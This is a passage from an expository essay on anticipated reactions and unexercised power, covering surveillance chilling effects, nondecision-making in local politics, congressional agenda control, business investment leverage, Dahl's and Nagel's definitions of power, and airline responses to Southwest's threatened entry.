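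*Under Surveillance*, an experiment by the communication researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff, tested more directly how a reminder about surveillance affects people's willingness to express minority opinions online. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, she showed 255 participants an invented Facebook post about American airstrikes against the Islamic State in Iraq. Participants who knew about surveillance and supported it were more willing to speak when they thought most people agreed with them, and less willing when they thought they were in the minority. Those who merely tolerated surveillance showed the same pattern more weakly. So the people who became less willing to speak were not mainly those who objected to surveillance. But Stoycheff measured how willing people were to respond to an invented post, and they may behave differently among friends.

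### Objections to the evidence

Some researchers doubt that such effects last. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* followed American internet users from May 2013 to January 2014. Views of Wikipedia's article on surveillance rose by 75% after Snowden's disclosures but were back to normal by the fifth week. Use of Tor, a system that hides a person's location and browsing, rose by up to 10%, but only from the third week to the fifth. There were far fewer searches for PRISM, one of the surveillance programs he disclosed, than for the birth of a British prince.

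These figures show that public interest in privacy faded quickly, but they don't contradict Penney's. People can avoid an article about dirty bombs without effort or continued interest in the news, whereas they have to find and install Tor. Because the Google data ended in December 2013, Penney's figures are the main evidence here for a lasting effect. The switch to phones makes his figures less reliable as evidence of a lasting effect than of the immediate drop.

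Surveys depend on people describing their own behavior accurately. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 22% of American adults said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the disclosures. Penney warns that survey respondents tend to exaggerate their concern for privacy. They may also understate their self-censorship because it embarrasses them or, as Link suggests, because they no longer notice it. Page-view counts avoid both problems, but they don't show why someone did not open a page.

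Another survey, *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017), compared several kinds of threat. According to Daymude and colleagues, it found that a personal legal threat or the certainty of government surveillance led to more self-censorship than a law that merely forbade something. This is compatible with Link's account of vagueness, because a specific threat can have a stronger effect on the person who receives it, while a vague one reaches many more people.

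American courts have often refused to hear complaints that surveillance causes self-censorship. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people sued over the US Army's surveillance of lawful political groups, saying that it chilled their speech. The Supreme Court dismissed the case, ruling that a "subjective chill" could not substitute for a specific harm or the threat of one. In February 2013, a few months before the Snowden disclosures, the Court applied the same reasoning in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* to lawyers and journalists who had avoided confidential conversations. They couldn't show that the NSA had intercepted their calls or was likely to, because the agency does not tell people whom it monitors.

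*Chill* argues that the Court misunderstood the plaintiffs' complaint in *Clapper*, which was that fear of interception had stopped them from talking. It also finds the Court inconsistent. In *Meese v. Keene*, the Court let a man sue because the government had labeled three films he wanted to show "political propaganda", which could have harmed his reputation and chances of re-election.

The Court has some reason for caution, because anyone who disliked a government program could sue over it if saying that they felt afraid were enough. But hardly anyone could sue if the Court required proof of what people would otherwise have said. *Laird* is a decision about who may bring a case, and it leaves open whether surveillance makes people fall silent.

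### Automated monitoring

Bentham's inspector could not watch every cell at once. Similarly, a government that relies on people to read messages cannot check them all, but software can. Daymude and colleagues note that authorities in many countries have used AI-based facial recognition to track and arrest protesters.

In their model, better surveillance strongly affects mild critics. When the penalty grows with the offense and surveillance (v) is 0.5, these citizens are willing to express dissent up to 0.35. If v rises to 1, they return to the official limit of 0.2, because the authority no longer overlooks small offenses. Only citizens whose boldness is at least as great as the severity of punishment still exceed it.

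Constant monitoring would also end the uncertainty that Bentham relied on, because people would know that a program was checking everything they wrote. But they might not know what it was looking for, particularly if its operators kept the criteria secret. They could then cross a vague limit by accident, with no hope of escaping notice.

Chatbots may cause more self-censorship than an encyclopedia does. Someone who asks a chatbot about dirty bombs has to put the question in their own words, often while logged in to a personal account. But a conversation with a chatbot feels private, and people who never think about who else might read it have no reason to hold back. Penney's figures can't show which effect is stronger, because opening an article reveals much less about a reader than asking a chatbot a question does.

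Public objections have delayed some monitoring tools. Daymude and colleagues cite Green Dam, filtering software that China planned to introduce in 2009, and Microsoft's Recall, a feature that regularly saves images of a user's screen. Both later returned in modified form.

### Obeying before anyone gives an order

Self-censorship usually means holding something back, whereas in anticipatory obedience people do what they expect an authority to want before it orders them to. The historian Timothy Snyder opened *On Tyranny* (2017) with a warning against such obedience, arguing that citizens who adapt in this way teach those in power what they can do. One of his examples is Austria in 1938, where local Nazis forced Jews to scrub the streets while other Austrians looked on. Many of those who joined in were probably acting on their own hatred, so they would not be a clear case of anticipatory obedience.

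A better-documented case involves American law firms. In early 2025, President Trump issued executive orders against several large firms that had represented his opponents or employed people who had investigated him. The orders threatened the firms' access to federal buildings and their clients' government contracts. In March, Skadden, Arps agreed, before any order had named it, to provide $100 million in free legal work for causes that it and the president both supported. Other firms made similar deals. Four firms sued instead, and by the end of June federal trial judges had ruled in favor of all four.

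Skadden was reacting to a power the president had just used against its competitors, much as officials in the Indonesian villages reacted to audits nearby. Settling may have made sense for the firm, since clients who depended on government contracts could have left long before a court ruled. The firms that sued took that risk, but every large firm stood to benefit if they won.

Settling had drawbacks too. Some clients moved from firms that had settled to firms that had fought, and some settling firms later learned that the president wanted to use their free work for more purposes than they had expected. Each deal also gave the administration more reason to expect the next firm to settle.

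## Issues and proposals that never reach the agenda

People hold back demands as well as opinions, sometimes because they fear a penalty and sometimes because they expect to lose. Suppose a tenant wants the town council to inspect rented flats. She never asks, because she thinks the council would refuse and her landlord would hear about it. The council has nothing to vote on, and its minutes show no sign that anyone was unhappy. Political scientists call the suppression of a demand before it reaches a formal decision a nondecision.

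Bachrach and Baratz introduced the idea in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), which criticized Robert Dahl's *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut. As Baldwin recounts in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, Dahl examined decisions about urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and found that different people had the most influence over each. Bachrach and Baratz objected that he had looked only at issues that came up for decision, so he could have missed a group whose power lay in keeping issues from coming up.

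### Ways to stop a demand

A demand can fail to reach a vote because somebody punishes the people who make it, for instance by firing an organizer. Rules can also stop it, as when a committee chair refuses to hold a hearing, or when a town settles everything by unanimous vote and so gives each opponent a veto. Prevailing values may make a demand seem so improper that nobody takes it seriously. People may also keep quiet about what they want because they expect defeat or reprisal.

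Issues can be kept off the agenda in several ways, but only one of them is an anticipated reaction: people stay silent because they expect a bad response. Jordan-Zachery's encyclopedia entry *Nondecision-Making* includes this silence alongside force, the threat of sanctions, and the norms and procedures that favor some groups over others. These often work together, because a person who has seen one organizer fired needs no further warning to stay silent.

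Bachrach and Baratz took their main example from a study of a small American town, given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, knowing that rural values dominated the town, that few of its leaders were professionals, and that it had a tradition of unanimous decisions. According to Bachrach and Baratz, the administrators stayed silent because they realized that the town's leaders could use their power and influence against them, and often did, not because anyone else had made a decision about the complaints.

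Bachrach and Baratz were less consistent about this kind of case than the example suggests. In the same article, they treated Friedrich's rule mainly as a reason to doubt apparent power, as with the president whose bills always pass. In their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, they defined a nondecision as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Taken literally, this definition excludes Springdale, where the leaders had decided nothing about the schools. Steven Lukes, in *Power* (1974), objected that institutions can keep issues out of politics without anyone choosing to.

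Dahl had defined power as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do. In 1976, he revised his definition of influence to include cases where one person's preferences, and not only their acts, change another's behavior. Baldwin reports that Dahl thought the revision made it easier to take account of Friedrich's rule.

### A commission that never objected

New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, submitted his redevelopment plans to a Citizens Action Commission that included many business leaders. The commission never vetoed one, and Dahl concluded that it had little power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would dislike. Dahl himself had noted how skillfully Lee estimated what the commission would accept.

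Raymond Wolfinger, a political scientist who had observed Lee and his lieutenants directly, argued in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) that the critics had misread the relationship. Dahl had much more evidence than the lack of vetoes, and by the early 1960s many people in the city thought the mayor controlled the commission. New Haven's renewal program was also unusually large, amounting by 1966 to about $790 in federal grants per resident, compared with an average of $54 across all cities.

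These figures make it unlikely that the commission stopped Lee from building on a large scale, but they don't show which projects he left out. Business leaders who welcomed new offices might have fought a plan for public housing in their own neighborhoods.

Wolfinger also pointed to cases where the supposedly powerful held back. In Seattle, a researcher identified a "power structure" of big businessmen, most of whom favored a law to weaken trade unions. They were afraid to support it publicly, and it failed. Even in Springdale, the village board sometimes gave in to a well-supported demand because its members feared that opponents would otherwise run against them.

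### Dirty air in Gary and East Chicago

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), the political scientist Matthew Crenson compared places where people had demanded clean air with places where they had not. He began with two neighboring Indiana steel cities that had similar populations and similarly dirty air. East Chicago passed a pollution control ordinance in 1949, but Gary did not until 1962.

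U.S. Steel had built Gary and was responsible for its prosperity, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies. In Crenson's account, which Lukes summarizes, the company's "mere reputation for power" kept anyone from raising the issue of air pollution for years. When activists did raise it, executives agreed that the pollution was terrible and then did nothing for or against a law. One activist thought the campaign would have achieved more if there had been a fight. The issue finally emerged largely because the state or federal government might step in. Even then, Crenson argued, U.S. Steel influenced the content of the ordinance without taking any action on it.

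Two cities are too few to establish much, so Crenson also analyzed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power, and where industry said nothing about it. A strong local party usually made the issue less likely to emerge as well. Party machines prefer favors they can give to particular supporters, whereas clean air benefits everyone a little. But where industry seemed powerful, a strong party made the issue more likely to emerge, apparently because the party could use it to bargain with industry.

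The party finding matters for the original comparison because Gary had a strong party organization and East Chicago had none when it passed its ordinance, so the party could account for some of the delay that Crenson blamed on U.S. Steel. The larger sample helps to separate the two influences, but leaders in a city that had done nothing about its smoke may have concluded that industry must be powerful, in which case the inaction created industry's reputation for power. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, admired Crenson's ingenuity but complained that he had turned the cities into "little more than statistical artifacts."

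Concern about jobs is another explanation for why people in Gary put up with dirty air. Lukes reasoned that people would rather not be poisoned, so Gary's citizens would have chosen cleaner air if they had been free and well informed, provided that pollution control did not cause unemployment. Baldwin replies that this condition assumes away the central question, because a steelworker might knowingly accept bad air to keep his job.

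Workers who kept quiet about pollution because U.S. Steel might cut jobs were still reacting to the company's power. But they may have understood their interests and decided that cleaner air was not worth the risk.

Officials elsewhere in the area felt this pressure. The Indiana Historical Bureau's *The Politics of Pollution in "The Region"* (2018) quotes Carl Weigand, an air pollution official who struggled with a smelting plant in the Hammond and Whiting area in 1969. He said that sometimes a company only had to call a councilman or city hall and mention that it could move, and the rules would go unenforced. Such a call is a threat, even if polite, and if Crenson is right, U.S. Steel did not have to make one.

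### Telling fear of defeat from lack of interest

Wolfinger argued that research on nondecisions needs data that are hard or impossible to get, and that even the available data provide little evidence of who has power. Part of the problem is that people stay silent for many reasons.

Suppose complaining about smoke takes enough time and trouble that residents do it only if they expect to gain more than 2. Maria values clean air at 50 but sees only a 3% chance that a complaint would succeed, so her expected gain is 1.5 and she says nothing. Tom values clean air at 15 and sees a 10% chance of success, so his expected gain is also 1.5 and he says nothing either. The council can't tell from their silence that Maria has given up and Tom doesn't much care.

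If a new state law raised each person's chance of success to 12%, Maria's expected gain would be 6 and she would complain, while Tom's would be 1.8 and he would stay quiet. The issue emerged in Gary when outside governments threatened to act, which suggests that the city had some residents like Maria. But the publicity around those threats may also have persuaded people like Tom to care more.

Even Maria's silence does not prove that anyone has power over her. Wolfinger cites the economist Mancur Olson, who showed that people who want something for their whole community may still leave the work to others, because one more voice rarely changes the result. Her 3% could reflect a steel company's influence or simply the size of the city.

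Wolfinger also thought the definition in *Power and Poverty* was too broad, since it seemed to count every victory by a decision-maker as a nondecision. In their study of Baltimore, Bachrach and Baratz counted both conservative appointments to city boards and liberal majorities on city task forces as nondecisions. They also included a business association's support for racial integration, because it helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents divided. It is hard to think of anything the city could have done that would have counted against the theory.

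Debnam objected instead that the concept confuses covert control by particular people with the general tendency of institutions to favor some groups. He argued that if researchers can show that somebody intended to keep an issue from advancing, they can study this like any other use of power. Merelman (1968), in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power*, also wanted to concentrate on visible acts. He thought that past and present demonstrations of power were the least fallible guide to what people now expect. This approach would work poorly in Gary if U.S. Steel's reputation rested on its size and importance to the city rather than on anything it had done to its opponents.

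Bachrach and Baratz expected the objection that nobody can observe a nonevent, and answered that a researcher can still find the grievance and the values and rules that block it. The Springdale administrators, for example, never made their complaints public, but the researchers who studied the town learned of them. If a researcher finds no grievance, open or hidden, *Power and Poverty* says to presume that people agree with the way things are.

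In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), a reply to Debnam, Bachrach and Baratz argued that in a stable political system, power belongs mainly to the people who shape its norms, precedents and procedures. Studies of decisions take these as given and so miss most of the power. But in a note, they conceded that their own approach might be too narrow where nobody dissents, because it relied on what people felt they wanted.

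Lukes argued that the most effective power shapes people's wants so that they never form a grievance. He suggested looking for this power by observing what people do when control relaxes or a way out appears, as when Indian Untouchables converted in large numbers to religions that preached equality.

Searching for grievances works much better for anticipated reactions, because a person who has given up on a demand usually knows what she wanted and may tell an interviewer she trusts. The critics have a stronger case when a researcher finds no grievance and still insists that power is the reason.

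### Bills that leaders do not schedule

Legislatures have better records than town councils. One example of nondecision-making in *Power and Poverty* is the Rules Committee of the US House of Representatives, which controls how most major bills reach the floor. In the veto model, the legislature can get most of what it wants by choosing what to propose. The leaders of a majority party can also gain by proposing nothing.

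Suppose policy is again a point on a line from 0 to 100, and the existing policy is 60. The typical member of the whole chamber wants 50, but the typical member of the majority party wants 70. A bill to move policy to 50 would pass with votes from the minority party and a few members of the majority party, even though most of the majority party would vote against it. The party's leaders can prevent this by never scheduling the bill. They would do the same for any existing policy between 50 and 90, because most of their party would rather keep it than move to 50.

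The political scientists Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins tested this idea in *Setting the Agenda* (2005). They counted a party as "rolled" when the House passed a bill that most of the party's members voted against. Over more than a century, the majority party was rolled on fewer than 5% of final votes on House bills, while the minority party was rolled far more often.

The political scientist Keith Krehbiel replied in 2007 that parties could have very different roll rates even if neither controlled the agenda. Suppose existing policies are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the chamber moves every one of them to 50. If the typical minority member wants 20, the chamber will roll the minority half the time. If the typical majority member wants 55, it will roll the majority only 10% of the time, because that party is close to the center, but if the typical majority member wants 70, the figure rises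 to 40%. A very low roll rate for the majority is therefore good evidence of agenda control only when that party is some distance from the center.

A leader who refuses to schedule a bill is exercising power, even though no vote takes place. Anticipated reaction occurs earlier, when a member doesn't draft a bill because she expects the leaders to block it. Roll rates can't measure how often this happens, and neither can a count of the bills that die in committee, since members also introduce many bills just to please their voters.

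Members occasionally force a vote on a bill that the leaders have held back. In 2025, House Republican leaders declined to schedule a bill requiring the Justice Department to release its files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Under House rules, 218 of the 435 members can force a vote by signing a petition. Only four Republicans signed, but together with the Democrats they reached 218 on November 12. Six days later, the House passed the bill by 427 votes to 1.

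More members voted for the bill than had wanted it all along. President Trump dropped his opposition two days before the vote, and few politicians would have wanted to explain voting against it. Many Republicans apparently preferred not to vote on it at all, and they could avoid doing so while the leaders controlled the agenda.

### Firms that can invest elsewhere

The steel companies' power over Indiana's cities is an example of a power that business has more generally. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in every market economy. Voters punish governments for unemployment, so governments need firms to invest and hire, but they cannot order firms to. A finance minister who expects a new tax to drive away investment may therefore drop the idea before anyone outside the ministry hears of it.

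Lindblom later compared the market to a prison, because its punishments are automatic. A firm that cancels a factory after a tax increase may have no wish to punish the government; the factory would just no longer be profitable. Carrying out the "threat" is the firm's best choice, so it doesn't have the problem that Anna had with her reference or that governments have with nuclear threats.

A tax on profits need not make investment less attractive, as Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein showed in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988). In a simplified example, a firm can invest 100 now and receive 110 next year, a return of 10%. The government introduces a 40% tax on profits but lets firms deduct whatever they invest. The deduction saves the firm 40 in tax, so the investment costs it 60. Next year, the firm pays 44 in tax on the 110 and keeps 66, still a 10% return on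 60. The owners have less to spend, but as much reason to invest as before.

The danger is that the tax deters investment before it takes effect. If the firm expects the tax to start next year, it gets no deduction now. It would spend 100 and keep only 66, so it doesn't invest. The government may respond to the fall in investment by abandoning a policy that would have done little damage once it was in place. The example assumes that the firm has no better option elsewhere. If it could earn more from a project that it can carry out in only one country, it might still choose a country without the tax.

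Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argued in *Business Power and Social Policy* (2002) that firms' power to withhold investment varies, and that researchers can test for it by looking at what happens when it changes. In the United States, this power should be strongest when the states make policy, because firms can move between states much more easily than they can leave the country.

Unemployment insurance is a good example of a proposal held back by anticipated reactions. Before 1935, states worried that taxing employers to pay for it would drive employers to other states, and only Wisconsin had passed a law. The Social Security Act of 1935 then taxed employers in every state but forgave up to 90% of the tax if they paid into an approved state program. A state without a program could no longer save employers much money, and by the middle of 1937 every state had passed a law. The Depression had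 also increased demand for such programs, so the new tax may not fully explain the change, but in the five years before the tax, hard times alone had led only one state to pass a law.

A recent case involves where technology companies incorporate. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, and their taxes and fees provide more than a quarter of the state's revenue. In January 2024, a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, and the company moved its incorporation to Texas that June. Early in 2025, newspapers reported that Meta, Facebook's owner, was considering leaving too. In March, Delaware passed a law that made it harder for shareholders to challenge deals involving a company's controlling owners.

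Supporters of the law said openly that they wanted to keep companies in the state, so there is little need to guess at the motive. Some also believed that the courts had become too strict and might have wanted a change even if nobody had threatened to leave. Most of the companies that benefited had made no threat, but as in the Indonesian villages, a few visible cases nearby were enough to change what officials expected from everyone else.

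## How to tell an anticipated reaction from a coincidence

Delaware's lawmakers said why they had changed the law, but most people who give way to an unspoken threat don't explain why they did. If they always judge correctly what a powerful actor would punish, that actor never has to do anything, and its record looks the same as that of an actor with no power whose wishes other people happen to share.

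Suppose a town council has never passed a rule that the owner of the local factory opposed, and the owner has never complained. The councillors may be afraid of him, or they may simply agree with him. If frightened councillors never misjudged what he would accept, both explanations would fit this record equally well.

Now suppose that frightened councillors would misjudge him in 5% of years and provoke a public quarrel each time. The chance of 20 quiet years would then be 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, compared with 100% if the councillors agreed with him. If the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, 20 quiet years would lower the probability of fear to about 26%. A long quiet period is therefore slight evidence against hidden power. Mistakes are much more informative, which is why Friedrich emphasized the one time that the public forced the Foreign Office to change its policy.

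### When the effect comes before the cause

A cause normally comes before its effect. Herbert Simon observed in *Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power* (1953) that anticipated reactions seem to reverse this order. For example, a legislature may weaken a bill in March to avoid a veto that would have come in June. In a dated list of events, the legislature acts first, so the president appears to be following it.

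Cause and effect only seem reversed, because the legislature is responding to what it already believes in March. A list of events doesn't show those beliefs, so a researcher has to look for them in sources such as early drafts, private letters or interviews.

James March ran into the same difficulty in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence* (1955). As William Riker explained in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* (1964), March treated influence as the ability to restrict outcomes, so someone who can't narrow the range of what might happen has no control over the future. In one of March's examples, a congressman responds to a president's announcement. In a note, March set aside "for the moment" the possibility that the congressman's earlier activities had led the president to make the announcement.

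The main problem in identifying anticipated reactions is that influence can run in a circle. March used the term "closed loop" for a system in which a chain of effects leads back to where it started. For example, a voter's choice of party affects which party's claims about the economy she hears, which affects how well she thinks the economy is doing, which in turn affects her choice of party. A president and a congressman who each adjust to what they expect of the other are also in a loop, so we can learn little about who is influencing whom from the order of their public statements.

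March also warned that two people can act alike without either influencing the other. He gave the example of the premiers of Hungary and Romania, who in 1955 would both have been following Moscow.

### Dahl's chameleon

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Dahl defined power as getting people to do what they would not otherwise do. He gave the example of a man who stands on a street corner and commands American drivers to keep to the right. The drivers all do so, but the man has no power over them because they would have kept to the right anyway.

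Dahl measured power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = p₁ − p₂

Here p₁ is the chance of the response if the powerful person acts, and p₂ is the chance if he does nothing. Dahl imagined a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99%, so Dahl's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98.

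Dahl, March and a third colleague tried to rank 34 US senators in this way, using votes from 1946 to 1954. Ideally, they would have compared what the Senate did when a senator worked for a bill, worked against it, or stayed out of it. But nobody had kept systematic records of what senators did before a vote, so they used each senator's own vote as a sign of which side he had worked for. In the simplest version of the measure, a senator's score is the share of bills that pass when he votes for them, minus the share that pass when he votes against them.

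Suppose Senator Reed is a skilled persuader. The bills she supports pass 70% of the time and the bills she opposes pass 30% of the time, so her score, the difference between the two rates, is 0.4. Senator Vane persuades nobody, but he works out which side will win and votes with it. Every bill he supports passes and every bill he opposes fails, so he scores 1, the highest score possible. Dahl called such a senator a chameleon and noted that the Senate has power over him.

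A senator who always copies one powerful colleague will rank as high as that colleague on Dahl's measure of power. Dahl called such a senator a satellite. His example was Senator Hoey, who ranked near the top on both foreign policy and taxes, as did Senator George. If Hoey simply followed George (Dahl had no evidence that he did), his high rank would not be evidence of his own power.

Dahl thought the problem was easy to solve in principle, by counting a chameleon's votes as having no influence. But to identify the chameleons, a researcher would have to know what senators did before each vote. Dahl doubted that anyone could collect this information for many decisions, even in the Senate, which is unusually open and well documented.

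The measure can also miss real power. Dahl required the powerful person to act before the other responds. This rule helps expose figureheads, such as a company president whose officials comply at once with every new policy, when all the policies come from the head of the sales department. But it also leaves out the employee who turned down work for a competitor, because her employer did nothing and there is no action from which to calculate p₁. Jack Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, took up Dahl's suggestion that power involves a positive action.

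Getting what you want is no better a test than voting with the winners. As *power and luck* (2012) recounts, the political theorist Brian Barry separated luck, the chance of getting what you want without trying, from decisiveness, the amount by which trying raises that chance. If a shop owner gets the local tax rate she wants in 80% of years when she does nothing and 85% when she lobbies, her luck is 0.8 and her decisiveness only 0.05.

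But suppose the council keeps the rate low because it fears she will move her shop. She still gets what she wants without trying, so Barry's definition counts this as luck, even though the council is reacting to something she could do. His broader idea of power, the ability to overcome opposition whether or not any occurs, fits her case better. To apply it, we would need to know what would happen if the council wanted a higher rate and she fought it.

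### Nagel's test

In *The Descriptive Analysis of Power* (1975), Nagel defined power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome itself. To tell an anticipated reaction from a coincidence under this definition, we ask whether the outcome would have changed if the actor had wanted something different and everything else had been the same.

The definition doesn't require the actor to do anything. It also restores the usual order of cause and effect, because the president already dislikes the bill in March. And it doesn't count the chameleon as powerful. Vane has no power over a popular bill, because it would have passed even if he had wanted it to fail.

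An actor can pass this test without knowing that anyone is obeying. The employee turned down the work partly because she thought her employer would object. If the employer had been happy for its staff to work for competitors, she would probably have heard this from colleagues, and would have accepted the work. The employer therefore has power over her decision without knowing about it. This is true only if she has some way to learn what the employer really wants.

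The answer changes for the employee who dropped a plan because he wrongly thought his manager disliked it. He would also have dropped it if she had disliked it, so her preferences make no difference, and by Nagel's definition she has no power over what happens to the plan. Yet he might have gone ahead if she had been unable to punish him. Her ability to punish him may therefore have affected his decision even though her preferences did not, and a researcher who asks about only one of these will miss any effect of the other.

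An employee who consistently got the manager's wishes backward would drop the plans she liked and pursue the ones she disliked. Her preferences would affect the outcome, but always to her disadvantage. Dahl allowed for "negative power" of this kind. He imagined a son who would otherwise have stayed home on Saturday, but who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn.

The test is less reliable when two powerful actors want the same thing. Suppose a minister drops a tax because the largest bank and the largest union both oppose it, and either could stop it. If either one had favored the tax, the other would still have stopped it. Changing one preference at a time therefore suggests that neither has any power, when both do.

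We can avoid this mistake by considering every combination of preferences. The tax goes ahead only if the bank and the union both favor it, so each one's preference decides the matter only when the other is in favor. This approach is close to Barry's view that an actor has more power the greater the range of opposing preferences it can overcome. The method is harder to apply in practice, because it requires knowing what the minister would have done in situations that never arose.

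### Changing one thing at a time

Nobody can observe the same decision twice, once with a hostile employer and once with a friendly one. Researchers can approximate that comparison by finding cases where the power holder's preferences, its capacity, or other people's beliefs about that capacity changed while little else did.

Suppose a city gains the right to block large new shops but never uses it. Developers had been proposing 50 such shops a year, and now they propose 30. In similar cities that gained no such right, proposals fell from 50 to 45. If the city would otherwise have followed the same trend, the unused right accounts for 15 of the 20 fewer proposals. Someone who compared only the city's own figures before and after the change would have attributed all 20 to the right.

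A change in capacity affects only people who hear of it, and hearing of it also changes their beliefs. To isolate the effect of belief, researchers need cases where people learn something new about a power that has not changed. The Snowden disclosures provided such a case for surveillance, and the Danish letters did so, at least in part, for tax audits.

A change in the powerful person's preferences comes closest to Nagel's test. Suppose the chair of a committee that controls housing bills opposes rent limits. She retires, and her successor has the same powers but supports rent limits. If members start drafting rent bills before the new chair has scheduled or blocked anything, they were probably holding back because of what the old chair wanted. The evidence is better if the old chair left because of her age than if she lost an election, since an election that removes a chair may also change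 what the members want.

### Airlines that cut fares before a rival arrived

One of the most detailed studies of a change in capacity is about airlines. *How do Incumbents Respond to the Threat of Entry?* (2005), by Goolsbee and Syverson, examines what the major American carriers did when Southwest Airlines, a low-cost rival, became likely to compete with them on a route.

An airline that wants to fly between two cities needs gates and staff at both airports. When Southwest began operating at Washington Dulles in October 2006, it already served Cleveland but did not yet fly between the two. United and Continental, which flew that route, could now expect that Southwest might soon enter it. Goolsbee and Syverson found that Southwest had about an 18.5% chance per quarter of entering a route once it served both ends, roughly 70 times as high as when it served only one.

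Goolsbee and Syverson used a 10% sample of domestic tickets sold from 1993 to 2004. In that period, Southwest came to serve both ends of 704 routes that it did not immediately fly, and by the end of 2004 it had entered 533 of them. They compared each incumbent's fares on a route with its fares two to three years before Southwest served both airports, allowing for changes in each airline's fares generally.

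| Stage | Incumbents' average fares compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Three quarters before Southwest served both airports | 13% lower |
| The quarter in which it first served both | 17% lower |
| Three or more quarters later, if it had still not entered the route | 24% lower |
| The quarter in which it entered the route | 21% lower |
| Three quarters to three years after entry | 29% lower |

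The incumbents had therefore made about 58% of their eventual fare cut by the time Southwest served both airports, before it flew the route between them. The 24% figure may overstate the effect of the threat, because Southwest may have waited longest to enter the routes where incumbents had cut fares most.

Goolsbee and Syverson checked whether falling costs at the airports Southwest chose could explain the early cut by looking at what the same incumbents charged to fly from those airports to places Southwest did not serve. Allowing for those fares reduced the early cut only from 17% to 15%. They also found no cuts on routes to neighboring airports. When Southwest threatened a route to Chicago Midway, for example, fares to Chicago O'Hare did not clearly change. A general fall in demand for travel between the two cities would probably have affected fares to both airports.

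The incumbents may have cut fares to keep Southwest out, or to win their customers' loyalty before it arrived. Goolsbee and Syverson looked at 223 routes where Southwest started flying as soon as it began operating at the second airport. Southwest had announced these flights in advance, so the incumbents had little hope of stopping it. Fares on these routes were at most about 6% lower before it arrived, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests the incumbents cut fares mainly where they thought they could keep Southwest out, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out equally large cuts on both kinds of route.

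Under Nagel's definition, these results don't show that Southwest had power over fares, because Southwest presumably would have preferred its rivals to keep charging high prices until it arrived. The incumbents reacted to what Southwest could do, and passengers benefited without Southwest having wanted them to.

### A second look at the airlines

Lawford (2025), in *Network Effects and Incumbent Response to Entry Threats*, repeated the analysis with data from 1999 to 2022. Incumbents' fares fell by up to 8% once Southwest served both airports but before it entered the route, and by 18% in all, so close to half of the cut again came before entry. When Lawford allowed for correlation between an airline's fares on the same route from quarter to quarter, the cut before entry was no longer clearly different from chance, though the cut after entry remained clear.

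Lawford also pointed out that in the original study, fares had been falling for nearly two years before Southwest served both airports. Goolsbee and Syverson's explanation was that Southwest typically announced a new airport about six months ahead, and people in the industry would have heard of its plans even earlier. That could explain a fall that began three quarters ahead, but fares were already 7% lower seven quarters ahead. Southwest may have chosen some routes where fares were falling anyway, though Lawford thinks the incumbents probably did anticipate its entry.

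United's fares between Denver and John Wayne Airport in California fell substantially in the four years from 1999, although it faced no competitor on the route and no threat of one. Its fares also fell between early 2006, when Southwest opened at Denver, and late 2008, when Southwest began flying the route. The earlier fall shows that fares can drop without a threat of competition, so the later fall alone does not establish that Southwest caused it.

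In Lawford's data, incumbents also offered 30% more seats when Southwest first served both airports and 43% more when it entered the route. Lawford concludes that airlines now respond more by adding seats than by cutting fares. But the increase in seats began six quarters before Southwest served both airports, so it is open to much the same objection as the early fare cuts in the original study.

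Not every airline that serves both airports is a serious threat, and Gayle and Wu (2013) questioned whether incumbents always see such airlines that way. According to Lawford, they studied many airlines in 2007 and found that fares were only 1% lower with one more potential competitor, compared with 4.5% lower with one more actual competitor. Fares were 8% higher if the potential competitor belonged to the same alliance as an incumbent. An alliance partner may be just as able to enter a route but have less reason to, so this result fits the idea that incumbents respond to how likely a rival is to enter.

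### Missing silent power and seeing it everywhere

Researchers who count only vetoes, punishments and public quarrels will miss power that is never exercised. Those who look for reactions can also miss them if their baseline starts too late. Lawford describes a study by Tan that found no fare cuts in the year before Southwest entered a route. Tan compared fares with their level 9 to 12 quarters before entry. On the Denver route, Southwest already served both airports for three of those four quarters, so the baseline may already have included any early cut.

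A comparison group can hide an effect if its members also react to the threat. If airlines had responded to Southwest by cutting fares everywhere, the threatened routes would have looked no different from the rest. Researchers can also miss an effect by measuring the wrong response, such as looking only at fares when airlines were adding seats. And if they average a few serious threats with many empty ones, the result may be close to zero even though the serious threats had large effects.

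The opposite mistake is to assume that whoever benefits from an outcome caused it. The beneficiary may be lucky, may be a "chameleon" who adopts whatever position is likely to win, or may want the same thing as someone more powerful. It is also circular to infer that a company is powerful because nobody challenges it, then use its power to explain why nobody does. This problem may affect even Crenson's interviews.

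Some accounts of hidden power, like Bachrach and Baratz's of Baltimore, would fit almost any outcome. In his critique of work on nondecisions, Merelman cited Karl Popper's criterion of falsifiability, that a scientific theory must rule something out. Wolfinger complained that this work also relied on unrealistic assumptions about political life.

Someone who thinks the councillors are afraid of the factory owner should say beforehand what would count against that explanation. For example, suppose he sells the factory to a company that has no objection to stricter rules, and everyone in town knows this. If the councillors had been holding back out of fear, some of them should soon propose the rules they had wanted. If several years pass and nobody does, they probably agreed with him all along.

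## Whether being in someone's power is harmful when it is not used

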